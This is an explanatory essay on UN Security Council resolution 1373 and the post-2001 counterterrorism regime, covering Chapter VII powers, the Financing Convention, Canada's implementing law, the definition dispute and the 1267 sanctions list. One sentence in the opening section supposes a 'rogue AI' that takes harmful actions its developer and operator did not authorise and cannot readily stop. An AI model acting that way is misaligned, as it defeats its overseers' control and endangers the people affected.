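# Security Council Resolution 1373 and the global counterterrorism regime after 2001

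## The Security Council's powers, and terrorism law before September 2001

The United Nations Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists safe haven. It also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of the Council's own members, to monitor what states did. Rules that bind states usually come from treaties, which governments can decline to join, but resolution 1373 applied at once to all 189 states that then belonged to the UN. A large apparatus of national laws, sanctions and monitoring has since grown up around it. The Council would need the same powers to bind all states against rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues harmful actions its developer and operator did not authorise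 and cannot readily stop.

### How the Council binds states

The Council has fifteen members. The Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, gives permanent seats to China, France, Russia (still listed as the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot serve consecutive terms. For decisions on non-procedural matters, Article 27 requires nine votes in favour, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which in practice means that none of them votes against. UN Geneva's *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted* (2024) notes that some drafts on the Gaza war fell short of nine votes and that permanent members vetoed others.

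The Council's power to give orders comes from a handful of Charter articles. Article 39 opens Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, and requires the Council to determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists before it uses the powers in the rest of the chapter. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so in effect a threat is whatever nine members agree to call one, provided no permanent member votes against. Before September 2001 the Council had made that finding about particular terrorist acts. According to *The Sources of International Norms and Standards*, a legal handbook from the International Monetary Fund, resolution 1373 was the first to make the finding about terrorism in general, by declaring that "any act of international terrorism" is such a threat.

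Once the Council has made its finding, Article 41 lets it decide on measures short of armed force. The article says these "may include" cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic ties. It does not mention ordering states to pass criminal laws, but the words "may include" leave the list open, and lawyers still argue about what else the article allows.

Under Article 25, states that join the UN agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so no parliament has to ratify a resolution before it binds. Article 48 allows the Council to address an order to all members or only to some. Under Article 103, a state's Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement, so a government cannot refuse a Council order because, for example, an extradition treaty forbids what the order demands. It also cannot refuse on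 the ground that criminal law is its own affair. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

All this applies to the Council's decisions. The Council also makes recommendations, and the verb usually shows which is which. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, while "calls upon" signals a request. The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which is agreed by consensus and imposes no new obligations. Resolution 1269, adopted in October 1999, already contained some elements of what became resolution 1373, but the Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII and, as the IMF handbook notes, it was not binding.

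Resolution 1373 uses both kinds of language. Its first two paragraphs open with "decides" and its third with "calls upon". The IMF lawyers doubted that a government drafting its new laws should make much of the distinction, since the Council had said it was determined to see the resolution fully implemented and had told its committee to monitor all of it. That is sound practical advice, but it rests on political pressure and doesn't remove the legal difference between the two terms.

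### Treaties that bound only their members

Before the September 2001 attacks, the law on terrorism consisted of separate treaties, most of which governments had negotiated after a particular kind of attack. A 1963 convention covered offences on board aircraft. Others followed on the seizure of aircraft in 1970, sabotage of civil aviation in 1971, attacks against diplomats in 1973, hostage-taking in 1979 and nuclear material in 1980. Three more in 1988 dealt with airports, ships and offshore platforms. A 1991 convention covered the marking of plastic explosives, and one in 1997 covered terrorist bombings.

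Most of these treaties require each member state to make the conduct in question a crime under its own law and to help other members pursue offenders. They do not bind states that have not joined. The Terrorist Bombings Convention entered into force only on 23 May 2001, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 107-2* counted 45 parties to it, when the UN had 189 members. Such gaps lasted for years. When the Bahamas ratified a later treaty in 2005, its government declared that it had still not joined five of the nine conventions from 1970 to 1997, including those on bombings and on attacks against ships.

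The General Assembly had also adopted declarations against terrorism in 1994 and 1996, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. Binding measures existed against one regime, the Taliban, which then controlled most of Afghanistan. The Council had frozen the Taliban's funds in October 1999 for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden.

The most important treaty for resolution 1373 is the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999), or Financing Convention. In May 1998, the foreign ministers of the G8, a group of large industrial states, named terrorist fund-raising as a priority. France proposed a text that autumn, a General Assembly committee worked on it for about a year, and the Assembly adopted it on 9 December 1999.

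The 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention made financing terrorism an offence separate from the violence itself. Under Article 2, a person commits the offence by wilfully and unlawfully providing or collecting funds, intending that they be used for a terrorist act or knowing that they will be. The offence is complete even if no attack takes place and the money is never spent on one. The convention also had to define a terrorist act, which governments had long found hard to agree on. It uses the offences in the nine conventions of 1970 to 1997 and adds a definition of its own: an act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else taking no active part in an armed conflict, whose purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it.

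Parties also had to prosecute or extradite suspects, and could not cite bank secrecy to refuse help with a foreign investigation. The treaty was weaker on prevention. It required states to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, but states only had to "consider" most of the detailed measures. These came from the non-binding recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

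The Convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, and in September 2001 it had four. Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists ratifications by Botswana and Sri Lanka (both on 8 September 2000), the United Kingdom (March 2001) and Uzbekistan (July 2001). The Convention was therefore not yet binding on the day of the attacks, even on the states that had ratified it.

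### Seventeen days

The Council met the day after the attacks. *UN Security Council Takes Strong Stand Against Terrorists* (Aita, 2001), a report for the US State Department, describes how the Council's president for that month, the French ambassador Jean-David Levitte, asked members to vote by standing instead of raising their hands, which the Council had never done before. They adopted resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks, treated them as a threat to international peace and affirmed the right of self-defence. It called on all states to work together to bring those responsible to justice, but it did not list laws for them to pass.

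At that point the United States had only an acting representative at the UN. John Negroponte presented his credentials as ambassador on 19 September and met Levitte the next day. Journalists mostly wanted to know whether Washington would seek authority to use force, and *U.S. Begins Consultations at UN* (Aita, 2001) reported that Negroponte ruled nothing out. Diplomats pointed out that the right of self-defence made such authority unnecessary. The United States instead brought the Council a draft about money, safe haven and police cooperation.

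It proposed that draft on Wednesday 26 September, according to PBS NewsHour's *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001). On Thursday Negroponte told reporters that he hoped the Council would adopt it by Sunday. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that Washington wanted the resolution passed before the General Assembly's debate on terrorism, which was due to open on Monday. The Council adopted it on Friday night.

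The official record of the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001) fills barely a page. Levitte opened the meeting at 9.55 p.m., referred to a draft "prepared in the course of the Council's prior consultations", asked whether anyone objected to an immediate vote, and called for a show of hands. All fifteen members voted in favour. Nobody made a speech, before the vote or after it, and the meeting closed at 10 p.m. (A UN press release from the same night has the meeting start nearly an hour later and last three minutes, but it carries a note that it is not an official record.)

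Governments appear to have negotiated Resolution 1373 very little. About two days passed between the proposal and the vote, compared with more than a year for the Financing Convention. However, the Council bargained in private, Negroponte had been consulting since 20 September, and the public record does not show which passages other members asked to change. The short timetable gave the roughly 170 states outside the Council almost no chance to comment on a text that would bind them. Some of them objected at the time. PBS NewsHour reported complaints that the full General Assembly should have considered such a measure, and the reply of the British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, that the threat to peace was real and present.

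### What the Council took from the Financing Convention

The Council could adopt resolution 1373 quickly partly because much of the text already existed. The IMF handbook compares the resolution with the Convention clause by clause, and some of the resolution's wording is nearly copied from it.

| Resolution 1373 | Financing Convention | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1(b): criminalise the wilful provision or collection of funds for terrorist acts | Articles 2 and 4 | Nearly the same words, but no definition of a terrorist act |
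| 1(c): freeze terrorists' assets | Article 8 | The Convention covers money meant for an offence; the resolution covers the assets of anyone involved in one |
| 1(d): stop people making funds or financial services available to terrorists | None | New |
| 2(e): bring terrorists to justice, with penalties to match the crime | Articles 4, 9, 10 and 17 | Extends from financing to the terrorist acts themselves |
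| 2(f): give other states "the greatest measure of assistance" in investigations | Article 12 | Nearly the same words |
| 3(g): do not refuse extradition because a suspect claims political motives | Article 14 | A duty in the Convention, a request in the resolution |

Clause 1(b) is the central provision. It takes the phrase "by any means, directly or indirectly" and the pairing of intention with knowledge from Article 2 of the Convention. The full text, carried in the United Nations press release *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), shows that the Council changed the legal force of this language without much changing the words. States could choose whether to accept the obligation in the Convention, but the resolution imposes it on all of them with the words "Decides that all States shall".

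The Council left out important parts of the Convention. The resolution omits the Convention's definition of a terrorist act, so each government had to supply its own. The Convention does not apply to a crime committed within one country if the suspect is a citizen of that country and is present there, and no other state has a claim to jurisdiction. The resolution has no such exception. States cannot attach reservations to a Council decision, but they can adjust their commitments under the Convention to some extent. A state joining the Convention can exclude from the definition any of the nine older treaties it has not joined, as the Bahamas did, and several governments, including Algeria's, have refused the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice.

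In paragraph 3(d), the Council called on states to join the Convention but did not order them to. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, connects this to an older reluctance. Even in the very severe terms it imposed on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the Council only "invited" Iraq to ratify the treaty banning biological weapons. Respect for a state's freedom to stay out of the Convention looks rather formal, however, when Resolution 1373 also requires states to criminalise the Convention's main offence.

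Of the fifteen members that voted for this, only the United Kingdom had ratified the Convention, according to the dates in Verdragenbank. France, Russia, Ukraine and the United States had signed but not ratified it, and the other ten, including China, had not signed it. Szasz points out that the United States wrote the draft resolution before it had sent the Convention to its own Senate. It ratified the Convention only in June 2002, after Congress had passed the necessary legislation.

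Ratifications then came quickly. Of the first 26, 22 came after 11 September, according to UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*, and the Convention took effect on 10 April 2002. The attacks and the resolution were so close together that it is impossible to tell from the dates which of them led governments to ratify. Some governments took much longer, including China, which ratified in 2006, and Iran, which joined in October 2025, twenty-four years after the Council had required every state to punish terrorist financing as a crime.

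## What resolution 1373 orders states to do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* has nine operative paragraphs (the numbered ones after the preamble). In paragraphs 1 and 2, the Council gives states eleven orders, four of them about money. In paragraph 3, it makes seven requests. Most of the remaining paragraphs concern the Council's own work.

### Eleven orders

Paragraph 1 begins with a general duty to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts, followed by three more specific duties. States must criminalize providing or collecting money for terrorist acts (clause 1(b)). They must freeze "without delay" the assets of anyone who commits, attempts or facilitates such acts, and of companies and agents under that person's control (1(c)). They must also prohibit their nationals, and everyone on their territory, from providing money or financial services to those people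 (1(d)).

Under clause 1(b), donors commit a crime only if they intend or know that their money will pay for terrorist acts. Clause 1(d) covers payments that benefit people involved in such acts, whatever the money is for. If a man sends a known bomber money for a hospital bill, 1(d) covers the payment but 1(b) does not. However, 1(d) only tells states to "prohibit" these payments, and the Council did not require them to do so through criminal law until 2019.

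Paragraph 2 extends states' duties beyond financing. States must give no support, "active or passive", to people involved in terrorist acts, suppress recruitment, and cut off the supply of weapons. They must take steps to prevent attacks, including by warning other states early. They must deny safe haven to terrorists and their backers and stop them from using national territory against other countries. They must bring these people to justice, make terrorist acts serious crimes, and help one another's investigators. Clause 2(g) also requires states to use "effective border controls" and secure identity papers to stop terrorists from moving around.

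Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. Anyone can read the statute that creates a financing offence and see when it was passed, but no one could say when a country with thousands of kilometres of desert border had finished introducing effective border controls. The Council used the same wording for all states, including Chad and Switzerland, and set no standard of effectiveness.

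### Seven requests

In paragraph 3 the Council "calls upon" states to exchange operational information faster, cooperate on administrative and judicial matters, conclude agreements with one another, and join and carry out the terrorism treaties. It also asks them to check that asylum-seekers have not taken part in terrorist acts before granting them refugee status, and to prevent terrorists from abusing that status or avoiding extradition by claiming political motives.

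Suppose a government refuses to extradite a suspect because its treaty with the requesting state exempts political offences. Clause 3(g), on political motives, doesn't override that exemption because it is only a request, whereas an order from the Council would prevail over the treaty. Paragraph 2 still obliges the government to deny the suspect safe haven and bring him to justice, so it must prosecute him itself if it won't extradite him. If the case concerns the financing or support of terrorism, the government must also help the other state obtain evidence.

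The Council's choice of verb can also matter in domestic law. Some countries have statutes that let ministers carry out the Council's binding measures by regulation, without going back to parliament. Ministers normally can't use these statutes to carry out something the Council has only requested.

Still, lawyers cannot rely on the verb alone to tell whether a paragraph is binding. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice considered a resolution's wording together with the debates behind it and the Charter articles the Council had invoked. The court treated one paragraph as binding even though the Council had only "called upon" states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa. A lawyer could make the same argument about paragraph 3 of resolution 1373, but it is weaker there because the drafters used both verbs in one short text and presumably intended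 them to have different meanings.

Even the first progress reports were formally voluntary, because the Council "called upon" states to submit them to its new committee within 90 days, by 27 December 2001.

Paragraph 5 is a declaration rather than an order or a request. In it the Council declares that terrorism, and knowingly financing, planning or inciting it, are contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations. This gave asylum authorities a ground for turning people away, because the 1951 Refugee Convention denies refugee status to people whom there is serious reason to consider guilty of acts contrary to those purposes and principles.

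Clause 3(d) asks states to join the Financing Convention, which has led to some argument about how the resolution and the Convention fit together. Mirzaei Yengejeh's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism And Non-Proliferation*, considers whether the Council meant the resolution as a stopgap until the Convention came into force. But the resolution has no expiry date, and it continued to bind states after the Convention took effect in April 2002. He concludes that states now face two overlapping sets of rules on the same crime, which he finds confusing. He asks why the Council kept urging governments to join the Convention if the resolution was meant to prevail. One answer is that the Convention includes provisions the resolution lacks, such as a definition of a terrorist act and detailed rules on jurisdiction.

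### Canada writes a financing offence

In September 2001 Canada had signed the Financing Convention but not ratified it, and its Criminal Code contained no offence of financing terrorism. Resolution 1373 obliged Canada to create one.

On 2 October 2001, four days after the Council's vote, Canada's cabinet issued regulations under an existing statute for carrying out binding Council measures. The regulations froze the property of anyone on a list the cabinet would keep and barred people from raising money for anyone listed. Parliament then passed the Anti-terrorism Act, which received royal assent on 18 December 2001 and added the new crimes to the Criminal Code.

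Canada's definition of the prohibited conduct closely follows clause 1(b) and the Convention. Section 83.02 of the Code applies to anyone who wilfully provides or collects property, directly or indirectly, intending or knowing that it will be used to carry out certain violent acts. The section refers to "property" where the resolution refers to "funds", so it covers a donated truck as well as donated money. Clause 1(b) covers a state's nationals as well as people on its territory, and a separate provision extends the Canadian offence to citizens who commit it abroad.

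Whether a donor commits a crime depends on the offence's mental element. Canada's section 83.02 adopts the test in clause 1(b), which requires intention or knowledge. That test does not cover someone who gives to a charity and should have been suspicious. States can go further. Under the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000, it is enough that a person had "reasonable cause to suspect" that the money might be used for terrorism. Australia's 2002 law covers people who are reckless about that possibility.

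Canada also had to define which acts a donor must not fund, since the Council had not done so. Section 83.02 uses the definition from the Financing Convention. Elsewhere, the same act uses a wider term, "terrorist activity", which requires a political, religious or ideological motive and can include serious disruption of an essential service. It exempts protests and strikes that are not intended to kill, injure or endanger people. Both definitions were compatible with resolution 1373. The wider one applies in section 83.03, which makes it a crime to provide property or financial services knowing that they will benefit a terrorist group. This partly meets clause 1(d).

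Canada set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison for financing terrorism. The British maximum at the time was fourteen years, and the Australian maximum is life. The Council's only guidance is clause 2(e), which requires punishment to reflect the seriousness of "such terrorist acts". Read literally, those words refer to the attacks themselves and leave the penalty for financing open.

The freezing power required by clause 1(c) differs from the offence in that it needs no court order. The Canadian cabinet may list a person or group if it has reasonable grounds to believe that they have knowingly carried out, attempted, taken part in or facilitated terrorist activity. Once they are listed, nobody in Canada and no Canadian abroad may knowingly deal in their property, and banks must check continually whether they hold any. The government must go to a judge if it wants to confiscate the property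 permanently. A listed group can ask the minister to remove it and then ask the Federal Court to review a refusal. The judge may hear some of the government's evidence in the group's absence.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the people affected may never be charged. The Council ordered states to freeze the assets of "persons who commit" terrorist acts but did not say who decides that a person has done so, or on what evidence, so each government makes its own choice, known as a national designation. This is the main difference from the Council's separate sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban, where, as Mirzaei Yengejeh notes, the Council itself names the people whom states must sanction.

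### Why there is no definition of terrorism

Council members did not explain why the resolution does not define terrorism, but they probably left out a definition because it would have prevented a quick unanimous vote. Three of the fifteen members, Bangladesh, Mali and Tunisia, belonged to the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (now Cooperation), which had adopted its own terrorism treaty in 1999. That treaty exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation, an exemption the United States could hardly have accepted in the month of the attacks. Greenstock, the British ambassador, told the General Assembly days after the vote that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism", but a court cannot convict anyone on that basis.

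The Council came closest to a definition three years later. In September 2004 gunmen seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 300 people died. Russia then proposed what became resolution 1566, which the Council adopted unanimously that October. Its third paragraph describes criminal acts with three features:

- the attackers intend to kill or seriously injure people, or take hostages;
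- their purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it;
- the act is already an offence under one of the terrorism treaties.

On the usual reading, an act must have all three features, which makes the description narrower than many national laws. A cyberattack that shut down a payment system without endangering anyone could be terrorist activity under Canadian law, but it would not fit resolution 1566. Although the Council acted under Chapter VII, it did not order states to adopt the description. It "recalls" that such acts are never justifiable and "calls upon" states to prevent and punish them, so governments with broader or narrower definitions did not have to change their laws.

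The General Assembly has been trying to write a binding definition for much longer. India proposed a comprehensive convention on international terrorism in 1996, and in December of that year the Assembly set up a committee to work on terrorism treaties. The committee dealt with narrower subjects first. By 2011, as the UN Sixth Committee's *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 66th session* records, its work had led to three treaties, the ones on bombings, financing and nuclear terrorism, and talks on India's proposal were still going on. (The Sixth Committee is the Assembly's legal committee.)

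Delegates agreed on most of the text long ago, as the negotiators' chair, Rohan Perera, said in April 2013, the thirteenth year of the talks, in a press release from the United Nations (2013). The draft in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee Established by General Assembly Resolution 51/210* (2013) contains articles 1, 2 and 4 to 27. Article 2 defines the crime. Article 3 is missing because delegates could not agree on whom the convention should exclude. They had been arguing over that clause, then numbered 18, since at least the January 2002 session.

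The dispute over article 3 is partly about armed groups. The draft would leave the conduct of "armed forces" in wartime to the laws of war. Members of the Islamic organisation wanted it to say "the parties" instead, and to mention foreign occupation, so that groups such as those fighting Israel would have the same exemption. These groups could still be guilty of war crimes, but they would not be terrorists under the convention. The dispute is also about whether the convention should exempt government troops outside wartime whenever other international law governs their conduct, or only when they comply with that law.

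Both disputes were still open when Pieris (2024) reported, in *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, on that year's talks, which he had chaired. His working group met twice that year. Some delegations insisted on distinguishing terrorism from the right of peoples to self-determination, and it was also argued that the convention should not affect military forces. Pieris tried his own definition, based partly on a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. That protocol treats wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts, so he was evidently trying to bring the occupation question under the laws of war.

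It met twice again in 2025. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, some delegations argued that nothing justified postponing the talks indefinitely, while others thought formal treaty negotiations might be premature because states still disagreed on key concepts. The Assembly responded by recommending another working group for 2026, according to the Sixth Committee's page for the current session.

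In July 2026 the Assembly urged its members to "make every effort" to adopt the convention, as part of a review of the UN's wider counterterrorism strategy that passed by 140 votes to three. Prokerala's wire story *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reports that earlier reviews had passed unanimously and that the United States forced a vote this time because it found the document bloated and outdated. Israel and Argentina also voted against it. The vote is little guide to states' views on the convention itself. In an earlier debate, Argentina's delegate had complained that the lack of a definition harmed human rights and due process, according to a United Nations press release.

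India pressed again for adoption of the anti-terror convention on 6 October 2026. The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026) blames the delay on countries that want to protect "freedom fighters", and Indian diplomats give a similar explanation. This explanation is fair but incomplete, because it omits the argument over government troops. The UN Sixth Committee's *Provisional programme of work* schedules this year's decisions for 20 November. India has also asked for a planned treaty on crimes against humanity to cover the gravest terrorist crimes, according to ETV Bharat's *Terrorist Acts Meeting Threshold Should Be Treated As Crimes Against Humanity* (2026). The conference to adopt that treaty is not due until 2028.

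Resolution 1373 lets states define terrorism in almost any way they choose. The orders in paragraphs 1 and 2 do not mention the older terrorism treaties, and in paragraph 3 the Council only asks states to join them. Mirzaei Yengejeh argues that the Council bound every state to those treaties, whether or not it had joined them, by leaving out the Financing Convention's opt-out clause, but this seems to go too far. Other treaties do limit how states may define terrorism. States that have joined the Financing Convention must cover at least the acts in its definition, leaving out any treaties they have excluded. States that have joined the main human rights treaties must write criminal laws clearly enough for people to know what is forbidden, and must respect free speech and assembly. Some governments have nonetheless used broad definitions against their opponents.

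Differing definitions also make cooperation harder. A government that regards a suspect as a rebel or dissident can say the duty to assist other states does not apply because, in its view, there was no terrorist act. India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, made a related argument in July 2026, saying the convention would strengthen prosecution and extradition.

### What later resolutions added

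The Council has addressed terrorism many times since 2001. Four resolutions called for the most national legislation, but only three of them created binding duties.

| Resolution | Subject | Binding on states | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1624 (2005) | Incitement | Nothing new | Ban and prevent incitement; deny safe haven to inciters |
| 2178 (2014) | Foreign fighters | Make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism, or to fund or organise the travel; refuse entry to suspected fighters | Require airlines to send passenger details in advance |
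| 2396 (2017) | Returning fighters | Collect passenger details; build systems to use booking records; keep watch lists; collect biometric data | Draw up plans to prosecute, rehabilitate and reintegrate returning fighters |
| 2462 (2019) | Financing | Make it a crime to fund terrorists or their organisations for any purpose | Follow FATF standards; consider the effect on humanitarian work |

Presidents and prime ministers adopted resolution 1624 in person in September 2005, two months after the London bombings. The resolution does not invoke Chapter VII and only "calls upon" states to outlaw incitement, though Mirzaei Yengejeh writes that it "obligated" them to. The Council had reason to be careful, since a ban on incitement can easily conflict with freedom of expression, which the preamble mentions. The Council also told the Counter-Terrorism Committee to take the matter up with governments,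 so a state that ignored the request could still expect questions.

Resolution 2133, adopted in January 2014, is another request. It calls upon states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransom payments. Argentina's delegate said that this created no new obligation. Mirzaei Yengejeh agrees, because he regards ransom payments as a form of the terrorist financing that resolution 1373 had already outlawed.

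By September 2014 thousands of people had left home to join Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. In resolution 2178 the Council went back to giving orders under Chapter VII. It ordered states to make sure they could prosecute anyone who travels, or tries to travel, to another country to carry out, plan or prepare terrorist acts, or to give or receive terrorist training. A person can commit this crime at an airport, long before any violence, so prosecutors have to prove what the traveller meant to do on arrival. The meaning of "terrorist acts" again depends on national law.

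The Council turned a request about passenger data into an order. In resolution 2178 it called upon states to make airlines send passport details before arrival. Three years later, in resolution 2396, it decided that states "shall" do so. It also ordered states to develop the capability to collect and analyse booking records, which can show how passengers paid and whom they travelled with. Complying is costly because a state needs computers, trained analysts and the airlines' cooperation as well as a statute.

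Resolution 2462, which the Council adopted in March 2019, closed two of the gaps in resolution 1373. States must now make it a crime to provide money or financial services for the benefit of a terrorist or a terrorist organisation "for any purpose", even if nobody can link the money to a particular attack. The offence must therefore cover someone who pays a bomber's hospital bill, at least if they know whom they are helping. The penalty must also reflect the seriousness of the financing offence itself. FATF had already recommended such an offence in very similar words, so the Council made part of a non-binding standard binding on every state.

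The main orders in the newer resolutions 2178 and 2462 also require states to act consistently with human rights law, refugee law and the laws of war. Resolution 1373 has no such condition in its orders and mentions human rights only once, in the request about refugee status. Resolution 2462 also "demands" that all counterterrorism measures comply with international law. Aid agencies may have to pay for access to areas that armed groups control, but the Council only "urges" states to take account of the effect on purely humanitarian work.

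## The United Nations sanctions lists and the courts

Governments designate people and groups under clause 1(c) of resolution 1373, while the Security Council keeps a separate list, which predates the September 2001 attacks and covers only those tied to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. Lawyers call it the 1267 list, after the 1999 resolution that set up the committee in charge of it. People often confuse the two systems, but the difference matters to anyone who thinks their money has been frozen by mistake, because courts can usually examine a government's own decision but have struggled with one that the Council has made for every state.

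### Two kinds of list

The 1267 committee has the same fifteen member states as the Counter-Terrorism Committee, but it chooses which names go on the sanctions list, while the Counter-Terrorism Committee monitors what governments do about terrorism in general.

| | 1267 list | National designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the names | The 1267 committee, by consensus | Each government |
| Who can be on it | People and groups tied to Al-Qaida or Islamic State | Anyone the government believes is involved in terrorism |
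| Who must freeze the assets | All states | The state that made the designation, and any others that decide to follow it |
| Other measures | Travel ban and arms embargo | Whatever national law adds |
| Where to object | The Ombudsperson | National authorities and courts |

The European Union and the United States have both frozen Hamas's assets, but Hamas is not on the 1267 list because it isn't part of Al-Qaida or Islamic State, and the Council has never kept a general list of terrorists. A bank in Brussels must freeze a Hamas account, but a bank in Turkey, whose government does not regard Hamas as a terrorist group, does not have to.

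The European Union keeps three lists, which adds to the confusion. The first copies the Council's names into EU law. The second, which includes Hamas, is for resolution 1373. Since 2016, the third has allowed the EU to sanction supporters of Islamic State and Al-Qaida whom the Council has not named. That list names 15 people and eight groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions against ISIL and Al-Qaeda through 2027*.

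### From the Taliban to Islamic State

The list grew out of sanctions that the Security Council imposed on the Taliban in October 1999 to make them hand over Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa. States had to freeze the Taliban's funds and refuse landing rights to their aircraft. These sanctions were fairly ordinary in that they pressed the rulers of a particular territory to meet a specific demand.

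The Council changed that in two steps. In December 2000, in resolution 1333, it extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told the committee to keep a list of them. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, it kept the sanctions but no longer tied them to Afghanistan. From then on the committee could list a person living anywhere indefinitely. It had no procedure for hearing that person's side, which had not seemed necessary when the target was a regime.

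In June 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, partly to help the Afghan government's attempts at peace talks. Several Taliban leaders are still on it, although the movement has governed Afghanistan again since 2021. The United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1988 (2011)* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the committee updated some of these leaders' entries with the numbers of new passports issued in Kabul that spring. The Taliban government presumably issued these passports.

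Islamic State grew out of Al-Qaida in Iraq, which the committee had listed in 2004, so the group was already under sanctions when it seized Mosul ten years later. In resolution 2253, of December 2015, the Council added Islamic State to the list's title and made ties to the group a separate ground for listing.

The current rules are in resolution 2734, adopted in June 2024. The American draft, issued as the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024), covers anyone who finances, plans, facilitates or carries out the activities of Al-Qaida, Islamic State or any of their offshoots. It also covers anyone who supplies these groups with arms, recruits for them or is "otherwise supporting" them, as well as companies that a listed person owns or controls. These terms are broad, but narrower than those of resolution 1373.

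The list is shrinking. In 2010, when it still included the Taliban, the committee finished reviewing all 488 names and removed 45. Sanctions Intel's *UN ISIL (Da'esh) & Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1267)*, an unofficial tracker, counted 248 people and 88 groups in June 2026. The committee removed three more people in October, which would leave 333 names if it made no other changes.

Some of the entries are also out of date. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) records that the committee removed Hassan Ghul, an Al-Qaida courier, only in May 2026, although a drone strike reportedly killed him in October 2012. Another man removed that day, also reportedly dead, was born in 1930. The committee adds few names. The Monitoring Team, a group of experts who advise the committee, noted only one new listing in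 2025 and worried that the list was not keeping up with the threat (United Nations, 2026). The committee added at least three people in March 2026.

### Twelve years on the list

Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti whom the committee described as a fundraiser for the Al-Nusrah Front in Syria, was on the list from September 2014 to October 2026. His case went through nearly every stage of the process.

Any UN member can propose a name by submitting a standard form and a statement of case, which sets out the allegations and the evidence. The committee does not require a conviction or even a criminal charge, because the Council regards the sanctions as preventive rather than punitive. The proposing state can ask the committee to keep parts of the statement secret and to withhold the state's name. The committee's notice on al-Ajmi does not name the state that proposed him. The United States had frozen his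 assets under its own law in August 2014, about seven weeks before the committee listed him.

The committee's secretariat then sends the proposal to all fifteen members, and the proposal passes if none of them objects within ten working days. In the autumn of 2001, members had only 48 hours to object. The United States was submitting long lists of names at the time, and hardly anyone wanted to be seen asking for proof.

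A member that wants more time can place a "hold" on the proposal without explaining itself in public. A hold can last six months, or nine in exceptional cases, after which the member must object or let the name through. One objection is enough to stop a listing. Both permanent and elected members have this power, though an elected member's hold lapses when it leaves the Council. China kept the Pakistani militant leader Masood Azhar off the list in this way until 2019.

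The less famous case of Hani Youssef, an Egyptian living in London, shows how a hold can work. Egypt proposed listing him in 2005. Britain placed a hold while it considered the evidence, then lifted it that September. The committee listed him two weeks later. By 2009 Britain had changed its mind and asked for his removal. It could have prevented the listing on its own by keeping the hold, but removing him required the agreement of every other member, which it did not get.

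Once the committee approves a name, it publishes the entry and a summary of its reasons, and Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates a notice. The government of the country where the person lives is supposed to tell them. Banks search their records for names on the list, so accurate details matter. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the committee corrected the birth date of Hamidah Nabaggala, a Ugandan it accuses of channelling money to Islamic State. For three months her entry had understated her age by seven years. The committee makes many such changes. On one day in November 2026 it altered 81 entries, according to *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026) on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that reprints the UN's notices.

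Every state then had to freeze al-Ajmi's property "without delay". The freeze covers "economic resources" as well as money, so a listed person can't sell his car or rent out his flat. Nobody may pay him a salary or give him anything else of value. He still owns his property, and his government can release enough for food, rent, medicine and legal fees if it notifies the committee and the committee doesn't object. Larger sums need the committee's approval. According to the United Nations monitors, the committee received five requests for exemptions from the freeze in the second half of 2025. It granted three, refused one and had not yet decided the fifth.

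States also had to bar al-Ajmi from entering or crossing their territory and prevent anyone from supplying him with weapons. The travel ban does not require a country to keep out its own citizens, so Kuwait could let him stay. It also makes exceptions for court proceedings and for journeys the committee approves case by case.

The committee reviews names it has not looked at for about three years. It finished reviewing al-Ajmi's entry in November 2020 and again in November 2024, and kept him on the list both times. Kuwait had released him from prison under a pardon a year before the second review.

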